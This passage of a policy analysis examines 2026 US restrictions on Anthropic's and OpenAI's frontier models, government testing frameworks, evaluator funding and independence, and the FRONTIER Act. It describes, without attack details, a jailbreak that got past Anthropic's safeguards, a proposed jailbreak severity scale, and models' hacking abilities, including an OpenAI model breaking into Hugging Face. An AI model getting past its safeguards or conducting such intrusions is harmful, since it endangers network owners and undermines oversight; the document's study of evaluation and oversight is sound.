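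Even if remote use can be an export, the letter raises other legal problems. The military intelligence provision names particular countries, but Lutnick's restriction applied equally to a British nurse and a Russian intelligence officer. Technology counts under the rules only if it is needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the law's requirements for public notice and consultation with other agencies. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

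Rozenshtein still found the legal framework plausible on its face, and more plausible than the Pentagon's earlier action against the company. Courts might also hesitate to second-guess officials on national security. But the doubts are serious enough that a developer could reasonably have challenged the order. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead, which was probably the quickest way to get its models back.

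### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. The day before the meeting, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had published a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for some users on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The annex named more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks" and that he had found suitable safeguards in place. He reserved the right to change the list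 at any time. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

The department lifted all restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick's letter listed three commitments from the company: to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

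Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company says researchers from the US centre tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the clearest evidence of a technical assessment in the dispute. If the centre also rated the old safeguards highly, its finding supports the return of Fable 5 but makes the original recall harder to justify.

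The remedy had little to do with the legal ground for the restriction. Lutnick had restricted access by nationality, but Anthropic restored access to foreigners without announcing a nationality check, and the new classifier applies to everyone. Officials seem to have been worried mainly about the safeguards, and export law was the strongest tool they had.

#### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

The dispute exposed a gap in assessment methods, since neither companies nor governments had an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

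1. How much it adds to what a user could do with existing tools.
2. How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little effort someone needs to turn it into a real attack.
4. How easily other people can find or obtain it.

Based on Anthropic's description, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first two points, because weaker models could do the same work and the technique unlocked only one type of task. It might score high on the third, since asking a model to fix code takes little skill. The total would depend on how the scale combined the four scores, which Anthropic had not specified in June. An assessor might rate the jailbreak moderate if the scores were added, but would probably rate it minor if they were multiplied, because an attack that adds nothing new would then score close to zero.

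Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help the evaluators, and computing power for government tests. These resources are useful to testing bodies with small budgets. The company offered them at the end of a dispute in which officials had switched off its two newest products, so it is hard to tell how voluntary the offer was.

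### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, which it had been showing to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick separately told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model.

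The limited preview began on 26 June, the same day as the partial clearance of Mythos 5. OpenAI had expected a staged launch, but not that the government would approve each customer or limit the number to around 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The company cooperated but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

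Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that OpenAI had permission for a broad launch, which followed on 9 July. According to Fortune (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. The US centre evaluated the models before the clearance, according to *OpenAI wins Trump administration approval to broadly launch its GPT-5.6 models* (2026), a summary of Axios's reporting in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. Neither OpenAI nor the government published a score the model had to reach, so outsiders cannot tell whether the changes, the evaluation or the passage of time led to the clearance.

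The sequence closely resembles the one in the June executive order. The government examined the model for about a month, selected partners then used it for 13 days, and the public got access after that. Officials treated the model as a covered frontier model before they had finished the classified benchmark that is supposed to identify such models, which was not due until August.

Officials continued to oversee the choice of partners after these two cases. In mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that AI companies needed government approval for their lists of early users. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

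### The August framework

The government announced its testing framework on 3 August without publishing it or disclosing when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. At the White House meeting the next day, officials told companies that they planned a public event to promote the unpublished framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

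What outsiders know comes mostly from people who read the text at that meeting or heard about it:

| Subject | Reported content |
|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary |
| What officials test | Hacking ability, on a classified benchmark |
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk; open-weight models exempt at first |
| Version to submit | As close as possible to the one for release |
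| Security during the review | Secure storage and detailed access logs |
| Public reporting of incidents before release | No process |

The framework gives the government a regular procedure, which is better than inventing one for each launch, and lets officials prepare tests before a company has a release date. But companies that were not at the meeting have little basis for deciding whether to take part, and Semafor reports that the industry expected some to stay out for this reason.

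Companies also need to know what protection they get by taking part. Suppose a developer submits a model, makes every change officials request and launches it, and a researcher finds a jailbreak three days later. The executive order would not prevent the Commerce Department from sending another "is informed" letter. It would be valuable for officials to assure cooperating companies a fixed time to repair their safeguards first, but without the published text, nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework includes such an assurance.

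### Sharing models with allied governments

The restrictions affected America's allies as well as its rivals. The wording of Lutnick's first letter covered staff of the UK institute, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards weeks earlier. The letter also cut off foreign organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their networks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the first organisations to regain access were all American. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about the international partners in Project Glasswing.

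Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found this hard to reconcile with the administration's willingness to sell advanced chips to China. Allied and American networks are also connected through shared software, banks and telecommunications. A flaw that a British hospital group could have found with Mythos 5 might also exist in the same software used in Ohio.

The issue returned in September, when the White House's request that American agencies go first led to the 17-day pause in British testing. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let the UK institute test its latest models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Conner asks whether the unpublished framework itself prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which was still unclear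 by October.

There are reasonable arguments for letting American agencies test models first. Each additional tester is another chance for a model or details of its weaknesses to leak, and an American agency may want to deal with a serious finding before a foreign government learns of it. Developers might also prefer to handle one set of requests at a time.

However, waiting reduces the value of a British test. If American agencies received a model on 1 March and used the full 30 days, British evaluators who had to wait for them could start only on 31 March, when trusted partners might already be using it. Any weakness the British team found would also be in the partners' copies. Testing at the same time would avoid this and give officials two independent results to compare. The institutes have worked together before, including on a joint test of Kimi K3 in July.

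The September pause should also make other governments trust testing agreements less. Britain had good relations with the developers and an institute they respected, yet it lost access at a third party's request. A country with a weaker institute and less influence in Washington would have even less reason to rely on an American company's promise.

### Licensing without a statute

A licensing system normally has an authority that can refuse permission, a standard that applicants must meet and a penalty for going ahead without approval. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States acquired the equivalent of such a system in 2026 without Congress passing a law. In its view, a series of steps, none sufficient alone, let the administration set the standards for a model, choose its first users and decide when the public could use it.

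The known facts fit parts of that description better than others.

| Decision | Known assessment | Who decided | Criterion made known |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Mythos model restricted, April | Anthropic's own tests | Anthropic | Too dangerous for broad release |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted, 12 June | Amazon's report; the government's analysis is unknown | Commerce Secretary | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
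| Mythos 5 partly cleared, 26 June | Commerce Department's review of diversion risks | Commerce Secretary | "Appropriate safeguards" for listed users |
| GPT-5.6 limited, 26 June | A month of previews for officials | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fully cleared, 30 June | US centre's tests of the safeguards, according to Anthropic | Commerce Secretary | Three commitments by Anthropic; no test score |
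| GPT-5.6 cleared, July | Reported evaluation by the US centre | Trump administration | None |
| British testing paused, September | None known | Companies, at the White House's request | Completion of American reviews |

The case for calling this licensing is strongest for Anthropic, which needed an actual export licence under threat of prosecution. When the restrictions ended, Lutnick used the language of a licensing agency, announcing that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

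OpenAI's case is less clear. No public order prohibited it from releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and it said it was complying with a request. The Center for American Progress argues that the request carried an implicit threat because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This inference is reasonable, but proving it would require knowing what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to cooperate, including its government contracts and the risk that criminals would misuse the model.

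The executive order disclaims mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer covers only one section of the order. Lutnick did not breach it because he acted under export law, but a developer planning a launch has to consider all of the government's powers. Four days before the letter, Just Security made a related criticism, arguing that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

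Some of the administration's allies were uneasy. Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that departing from the country's strategy of encouraging innovation would be "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

#### The case for speed and flexibility

Officials had practical reasons not to wait for a law. Fable 5 reached the public on a Tuesday, and the government learned of a possible jailbreak within days. If the jailbreak had been universal, hundreds of millions of customers could have had access to the best hacking model in the world. A public rule would have come months too late, and Congress had not created a faster procedure. In its discussion of the letter, Just Security concedes that Commerce may have had no option but a private order to one company, unless the government would consider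 broader safety rules.

Case-by-case decisions are also easier to correct. Lutnick could restore Mythos 5 for about 100 organisations, watch what happened and then release both models, all within three weeks. A fixed rule written in June might have used the wrong threshold and taken a year to revise. Because there are only a few frontier developers, officials can know each company's safeguards in detail.

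These are good arguments for an emergency power, but they do not justify withholding the criterion and the evidence from the company after the emergency has passed. They also apply poorly to GPT-5.6, which officials had been examining for a month. Discretion can also be abused. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly making one political party a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other, or delaying one company's model while approving a competitor's. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect such abuse.

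The main critics accept the power itself but want rules for its use. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. A law could let officials act on the day they receive a warning, but end the restriction after two weeks unless they showed the developer their evidence and an independent reviewer agreed. On that timetable, the government would have had to defend its case against Fable 5 by 26 June.

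Commerce could make part of the process more predictable without new legislation, if it has the legal authority it claims over AI models. Mayer Brown suggests that the department use 0Y521, an existing temporary category in its export rules, to publish a control based on technical features. Other developers would then know which abilities concerned the government before they received a letter.

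## Funding, independence and publication

The US centre seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June 2026, but its findings had little effect. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis published that July, describes the restriction as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the President, in which the centre played only a minor part. An evaluation body needs money and skilled staff to run good tests, and enough independence to report unwelcome results. Outsiders also need to see some of the results to judge the tests.

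### Budgets and staff

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026. Transformer puts the UK budget at almost six times the centre's because it also counts a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology, which brings the centre's funding to about $15 million this year. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

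*‘It feels like early COVID’*, Gold's August report for CNN, puts the centre's staff at roughly 30. DSIT, the British technology department, reported that the UK institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers took effect.

The funding gap between Britain and the United States is likely to widen. In October the British government promised the UK institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, that would be about $54 million a year, more than five times the American centre's regular budget. A House bill would raise the American centre's funding to $20 million, the most that the House Appropriations Committee's current ceiling allows, and another draft bill would authorise $100 million. Congress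 would still have to appropriate the money if either bill passed.

A small budget can limit an evaluator's independence as well as the number of tests it runs. Long agent runs use a lot of computing power. At the end of its dispute with the Commerce Department, Anthropic offered to supply some for government testing. An evaluator that depends on a developer for computing power may hesitate to publish something the developer dislikes.

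The centre's main strength has been its staff. Transformer reported that the centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, and identified Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. But in August Gold described Christiano as "previously" the centre's senior technical adviser, and the Associated Press later reported other departures. The centre has a team of 30, so losing a few specialists can end a line of testing.

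### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the centre's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. A former Anthropic employee who oversees tests of Anthropic and its competitors has a possible conflict of interest, but the usual remedy is to keep that person out of decisions about the former employer. Few people know how to test frontier models without having worked for a company that builds them, so excluding former employees would leave few candidates.

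Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's April statement, as quoted by The Daily Signal, had called Fall "the next Director" and praised Fall's scientific leadership. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, cited reports that the White House had forced out both directors. Public evidence does not show which account of Fall's departure is right.

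Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, then became the centre's acting director as well. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November. Raman also has to run NIST, a large standards agency. An acting head is in a weak position to resist White House instructions or to recruit scientists who want to know what the centre will be doing in two years.

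The UK institute has also had an interim director. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, took the post in September 2025. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

### The publication halt

Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The centre would continue testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause on 9 June 2026, in Amrith Ramkumar's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article.

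The Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to concern that criminals or terrorists could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The government has not confirmed this or given an official reason for the halt. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that the President's AI programme was "a whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies.

Rivalry between agencies may be part of the explanation. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A month earlier, the White House had made the centre delete its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, on the grounds that it would conflict with the coming order. Gold's sources say the centre also had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies. Fear of helping attackers could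 justify keeping test results secret, but probably not keeping the centre's experts away from other officials.

The centre has stopped publishing reports on its reviews of models, though the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two institutes published in July, was at least a partial exception. NIST has continued to release guidance on testing, including the draft uplift protocol in November, so the Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. Khanna also cites reporting that the centre's recent evaluations of Chinese models left out findings on propaganda and censorship. The AI Action Plan had told the centre to study that subject and publish the results "as appropriate".

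Publishing the Kimi assessment fits poorly with the reported security reason. Khanna quotes its finding that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". Kimi's developer was about to release the weights, so any attacker who read the assessment could soon download the model. Publishing a summary of tests on a closed American model should usually be safer, because its developer can still block accounts and add filters. American businesses also need warnings about American products, though officials might reply that the Kimi assessment was needed to warn them about a Chinese one.

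Unrepaired flaws and tests based on classified intelligence clearly need to stay secret. But the UK institute published how often Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated network, and it did so without revealing the attack. The American centre could similarly publish a short summary once the developer had made its repairs, giving the model version, the kinds of test and the main conclusion. The Commerce Department would have to check each summary for classified information, which would take staff time but would not require a general ban on publication.

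Members of both parties have objected. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd's office asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's involvement but argued that public findings help other researchers and warn companies about insecure Chinese models. In August Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to give the specific justification for the halt by 1 September. When the Associated Press asked about the centre in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions.

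Freedom-of-information law has not so far made the August framework public. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents on it and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

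### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October 2026 The Information reported that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the arrangement was informal. The centre still belongs to the Commerce Department, but in practice its staff may now answer to the White House.

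The White House official who spoke to The Information blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. The events of June support this argument. Cairncross, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were in the discussions about Anthropic's models, while the centre's director held technical meetings with the company and had little say in the result. Evaluators who work beside the decision-makers could correct a technical mistake before it becomes policy. Some people also expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House office may also handle classified findings better, although the centre could already test models in classified settings.

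Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Officials could also push for harsher findings against a company the administration dislikes. For example, the White House might be negotiating a contract with a developer when the centre finds that the developer's new model is easy to misuse. An official could ask for milder wording to secure the contract, or harsher wording to win a concession. Either request would go to evaluators whose new supervisors are taking part in the negotiation.

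No one has shown that a finding was altered. But the halt makes alterations very hard to detect, because the public has no original report to compare with what officials say. Cairncross, one of the two new supervisors, was among the officials who ordered the halt.

Britain is also moving its evaluators closer to the head of government. Under the July reorganisation, responsibility for the UK institute is to pass to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Transformer reported the same month that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the Prime Minister on AI. The institute has kept publishing results, so closeness to the head of government does not have to stop an evaluator from publishing. The American arrangement would be much less worrying with a formal reporting line,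 a permanent director and regular publication, and officials could adopt all three without moving anyone back to the Commerce Department.

### The NSA's double role

The NSA's role in the classified benchmark raises another independence problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA Director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake.

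The criticism slightly overstates the NSA's formal power. The Treasury and the cyber defence agency CISA share responsibility for building the benchmark and setting its threshold, and the NSA Director has sole authority only over decisions about individual models. In practice, at least the Treasury will probably defer to the NSA on what counts as dangerous hacking.

An invented example shows how an error in a benchmark could go unnoticed. The benchmark has 40 hacking tasks, and a model that solves at least 20 is covered. Six of the tasks are faulty and impossible to solve. A new model could solve 22 tasks if they all worked, but four of those 22 are faulty, so it scores 18 and is not covered. The people who wrote the tasks believe that they work, so they will probably attribute the low score to the model. The UK institute did once make a task impossible by accident. A second team that tried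 to solve the tasks would have a good chance of finding such faults.

Many regulators both write and apply standards. Aviation authorities, for example, set the safety requirements for aircraft and then certify each design. But a manufacturer can read the requirements, check the authority's reasoning and challenge a decision in court. A developer under the American order has none of these protections. The secrecy of the threshold is therefore a bigger problem than having one body write and apply the standard, though an independent assessor with security clearance could reduce both problems.

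### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving this job to federally funded research and development centres. These are research organisations that universities, nonprofits or companies run mainly for a government sponsor. The proposal names four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
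- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University

The Defense Department would designate qualified centres as third-party assessors, and federal agencies with the necessary clearances would make the final decision. The arrangement is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services for its own use. Under FedRAMP, an assessor examines a service's security and officials then decide whether to authorise it.

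The centres have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. This is an advantage over private testing firms, which may hope for repeat business from those developers.

The centres are less independent of the government. The proposal counts their existing relationships with the benchmarking agencies as a strength, and these do help with speed and access. But the NSA sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which would find it awkward to tell the agency that its threshold was wrong. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would also choose the assessors. It would be safer to pick a centre with a different main sponsor and let it report disagreements to the National Cyber Director or Congress's intelligence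 committees as well as to the NSA.

The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. Time may be the harder problem. If the NSA's tests took 20 of the government's 30 days with a model, an assessor that waited for the results would have ten days to repeat everything. The assessor could instead check the benchmark for faulty tasks before any model arrived, then review a sample of the records from each test. The order provides no new money, so an agency would have to cut something else to fund this work.

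Under the second half of the proposal, NIST would consult the directors of the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. One criterion might be that an organisation runs part of the electricity grid or maintains software that many hospitals use. A rejected company could point to the criterion it met, and competitors could see why a rival received the model first. Publishing the criteria would not reveal anything about the hacking tasks.

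Criteria based only on an organisation's function would admit too many applicants. There are thousands of rural hospitals and community banks, for example, and many of them could not protect a powerful hacking model from theft. The criteria would also need to cover an applicant's security and perhaps limit the number of partners in each sector. Of the Federation's two ideas, this one is cheaper and easier to carry out, because NIST routinely writes public criteria and the work would not delay any model's testing.

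### What the British and European bodies publish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on individual models by name. In July 2026 it published cyber results for the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and said it would test Kimi K3 in the same way once the weights were public. It has also published results for closed American models such as Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined results from two years of testing and found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Combined figures let AISI use private test results without embarrassing one company, but they are less useful to a customer who wants to know which company's safeguards are weakest.

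The institute chooses what to release, and it has a reason to be tactful because it needs the developers' consent to test their next models. Its reports are still useful evidence because they contain unflattering results, including successful attacks on every company's safeguards.

The EU AI Office has stronger powers but will probably publish less about individual models. The AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information they obtain from providers, and companies send their Model Reports to the office, not to the public. Signatories to the Code of Practice publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Act does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so its publication record is too short to judge.

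| Body | Public information on named models | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| US centre | Assessments of some Chinese models | Reviews of American models since the halt |
| NSA | None from the classified benchmark | Tasks, threshold and scores |
| UK institute | Results for selected open and closed models | Unpublished results and some test methods |
| EU AI Office | A list of models with systemic risk, required by the Act | Full Model Reports and companies' answers to officials |

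### Private evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators unusually close access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, announced that six people from the nonprofit METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the research nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

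Embedded evaluators can watch how staff use a model before its release and notice when a safety procedure is written down but not followed, which a government tester who has a few weeks with a finished model cannot do. This is particularly valuable for models that a company keeps for internal use, which the American government may never review. The evaluators' reports can also replace some of the public information about American models that the US centre no longer provides.

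Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for a public authority and banks cannot refuse them entry, whereas METR is in Anthropic's offices by invitation and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Neither company's agreements give outsiders access to a developer that doesn't invite them. METR has a role at both companies, so an error in its methods could affect what the public learns about two of the leading developers.

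Some tests require access to classified information. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave Gold the example of testing whether a model knows such information and might leak it. A private evaluator without access to the information could not recognise the leak.

In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Embedded evaluators could tell officials and the public whether a company was keeping its promises. They would have no power to stop a release, but if a company released a model despite a serious danger they had found, they could publish their objections, subject to redactions.

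## Why legislation is incomplete

Legislators have put only parts of an assessment procedure into law. The European Union and South Korea have gone furthest, but neither clearly requires an official test before a model's release.

| Jurisdiction | In law | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | NIST's general work on AI standards | Duties on developers; a legal basis for the US centre; a procedure for restricting a model |
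| California and New York | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Official testing; power to stop a release |
| Britain | Nothing specific to frontier models | Access to models; incident reporting; power to halt a deployment |
| European Union | Evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports, with fines | A clear right to test before release; a public limit on acceptable risk |
| South Korea | Risk assessment and incident response | Compulsory official testing; fines during the grace period |

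### Bills before the US Congress

The White House published a National Policy Framework for AI legislation on 20 March 2026. It covered child safety, copyright, liability and overriding state laws, but assessing frontier models was not a main subject. According to the law firm Proskauer, the administration wanted Congress to enact the framework by the end of the year.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The draft also includes outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). On 23 July, the sponsors introduced a revised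 version of the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

Obernolte also wrote a bill to put the US centre into law, which would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close or redirect it. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the funding the bill would authorise "insufficient" but withdrew an amendment to raise it, because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need.

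Two other bills would give officials more direct control. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require government testing before release. The AI Kill Switch Act, unveiled after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

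| Proposal | Main effect | Who would assess models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Policy Framework | Recommends national rules that override state laws | No new body | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Published frameworks and audits | Developers and outside auditors | Discussion draft |
| Bill on the US centre | Establishes the centre in law | The centre | Approved by committee in June |
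| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, audits and emergency orders | Developers, auditors and licensed verifiers | Introduced in July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Power to restrict or shut down models | The government | Unveiled in July; not enacted |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Testing before release | The Energy Department | Not enacted |

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The last action listed for the FRONTIER Act in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is its referral to two committees on 23 July. A co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on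 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act is the most complete of these proposals. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and license private assessors. According to Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers would fall into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it:

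- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and notify the Under Secretary of critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** also have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.
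- **Very large frontier developers** have revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years. They would hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" with access to unredacted records at any time. If this assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

The spending test improves on a rule based only on revenue, but a developer must meet both conditions. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and so could not adapt the Act to a dangerous model trained with less computation.

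The bill does supply a legal test of acceptable risk, which the European and American procedures lack. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and magnitude. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion a year and had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $10 billion a year, so the model would pass. If the chance were 3%, the expected loss would be $30 billion and the model would fail. The estimates of benefit and risk would both be very uncertain, and the people who benefited might not be the ones harmed by the disaster.

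The test also excludes smaller incidents, whatever their combined harm. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A thousand separate ransomware attacks that each cost $50 million would not qualify, even though they would total $50 billion.

#### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has five steps:

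1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, disclose the information behind the order and show that the evidence supports it.
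4. A final order requires written findings. It lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

If the Secretary had used this procedure against Anthropic on 12 June instead of an export-control letter, the company would have had until 22 June to request a hearing. The provisional order would have lapsed by 27 July unless a final order replaced it. Anthropic would have seen the evidence, and the government would have had to connect one jailbreak to a possible catastrophe.

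The procedure has gaps in judicial review and public disclosure. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the power itself is unconstitutional. The actual restriction on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, so a similar dispute could end before any judge reviewed it. The Secretary would have to send each provisional order to Congress within three days but would not have to publish it.

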